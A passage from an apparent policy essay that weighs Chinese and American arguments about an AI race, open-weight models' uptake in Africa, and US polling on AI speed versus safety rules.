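Chinese officials and state media reject the race framing with arguments similar to those of its Western critics. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. In Chen's article in the state-run Global Times, one expert argues that no winner can escape the risks of AI. The Beijing Review essay makes the same security-dilemma argument as Arbel and Tokson.

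Global Times' *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026) comes closest to the argument from spread. Like Tufekci, the editorial contrasts nuclear technology with AI models, which are easy to copy. It recommends treating AI like nuclear energy, which countries share and regulate, instead of like nuclear weapons.

The comparison with nuclear power works against the editorial's conclusion. Countries share nuclear power under inspection, and they guard the fuel. When Z.ai published the weights of a model that writes working exploits, it did something not so different from giving enriched uranium to anyone who asked. If AI can be copied as easily as the editorial says, that is a reason to be careful about what to share, as well as a reason to share it.

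China has an interest in this position too. The editorial explicitly presents open release as a source of strength, on the grounds that technology becomes powerful when more people use and improve it. Lim and Wen point out that a supplier gains leverage over countries that come to depend on its technology. Chinese experts also object to governance that would "lock in" existing advantages. This is a fair objection to a freeze that would leave America ahead, but it also serves China's interests because China is behind.

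The Chinese critics have an interest in the outcome, but they are right that a lead doesn't make its holder safe from copied models. Their position would be more convincing if China had made a sacrifice for it, such as holding back a popular model because criminals might use it. The limits on foreign access that Chinese officials discussed with companies in mid-2026 would not count, because the motive was mainly to keep valuable technology from rivals.

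### American confidence in the lead

American officials have similar reasons for what they say. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He also said China was probably "many years behind" in making chips.

The claim about chips is well supported, but Chinese laboratories are years behind in chips without being years behind in models. The claim about defence is only partly right, because a lead protects people only if defenders use the extra time.

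An administration that wants few rules and large exports of American technology also benefits if voters believe that leading is itself a safety policy. Officials may still be sincere, and anyone in Bessent's job would have reason to worry about Chinese models. But like their Chinese counterparts, they are calling a policy safe that they already wanted for other reasons.

The two governments' interests in open models partly coincide. CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* finds that both countries' action plans call for developing open models, and that both countries use them to gain influence abroad. Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen, who wrote the paper, want the United States to support open models more strongly to counter China. A rule against publishing the most dangerous models would therefore limit what both governments see as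 a foreign policy tool. This is probably a bigger obstacle to such a rule than any difference in values.

### The view from other countries

Governments outside the United States and China have had little influence on any of this. Vashistha (2026) objects in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Many people there use AI anyway, and the race looks quite different to them.

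In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes how African developers choose their models. Many have turned to Chinese open-weight models, but she warns against reading this as siding with China. In Uganda, developers built Sunflower, a multilingual model, on Alibaba's Qwen 3. For newer work they used Google's open-weight model Gemma, because its small versions need less computing power, fit on phones and can be trained to handle speech, which matters where many people can't read well.

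One Ugandan developer is weak evidence about all of Africa, but broader figures also show Qwen's appeal. Hugging Face hosts almost twice as many variants of Qwen as of Google's models. Developers can adapt open models to local languages and run them without paying for each use, which closed models don't allow.

A general ban on open weights would badly hurt many developers in poorer countries, while a rule aimed only at listed dangerous capabilities would hurt them much less. Sunflower's makers needed a small, cheap model they could train on Ugandan languages, and a model with near-frontier hacking ability would have been of little use to them. A common approach could probably win support in such countries if it promised to leave ordinary open models alone. But their governments would have reason to doubt that promise if Washington and Beijing alone wrote the list of dangerous capabilities.

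### What the public thinks

Most polls ask whether AI is moving too fast, which gives little evidence of whether people would hold the same view if China might pull ahead. An experiment that varies the argument people hear is more informative. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one with 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and reported it in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*.

They randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read no argument. The others read a case for staying ahead of China, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, or a warning that AI could harm all of humanity. Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it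 had to give up some of its advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. Their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so many apparently saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. The warning about an arms race lowered agreement with military investment by about 27 per cent. The other two messages made little difference.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade people by appealing to humanity as a whole, because that message hardly changed what people wanted, while a concrete account of how a race could go wrong did. But the messages were short, and the survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT, when few Americans had used anything like it. Its questions were also about military spending, so the results don't show how people would react to learning that criminals can download dangerous models.

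Later polls have asked more directly about speed. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants America to outcompete China, asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. The result is more credible because one sponsor had no obvious reason to want it, but the question didn't mention China.

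In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, respondents chose between moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI and a "careful controlled approach" that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach. The wording favored that option by mentioning a benefit but no drawback, such as the possibility that China might get there first.

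Another question in that poll provides stronger evidence. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building very powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23 per cent wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. But the more popular answer assumes that America is ahead and can make other countries comply. Voters who chose it may oppose rushing without accepting an agreement between equals, which Beijing would probably require.
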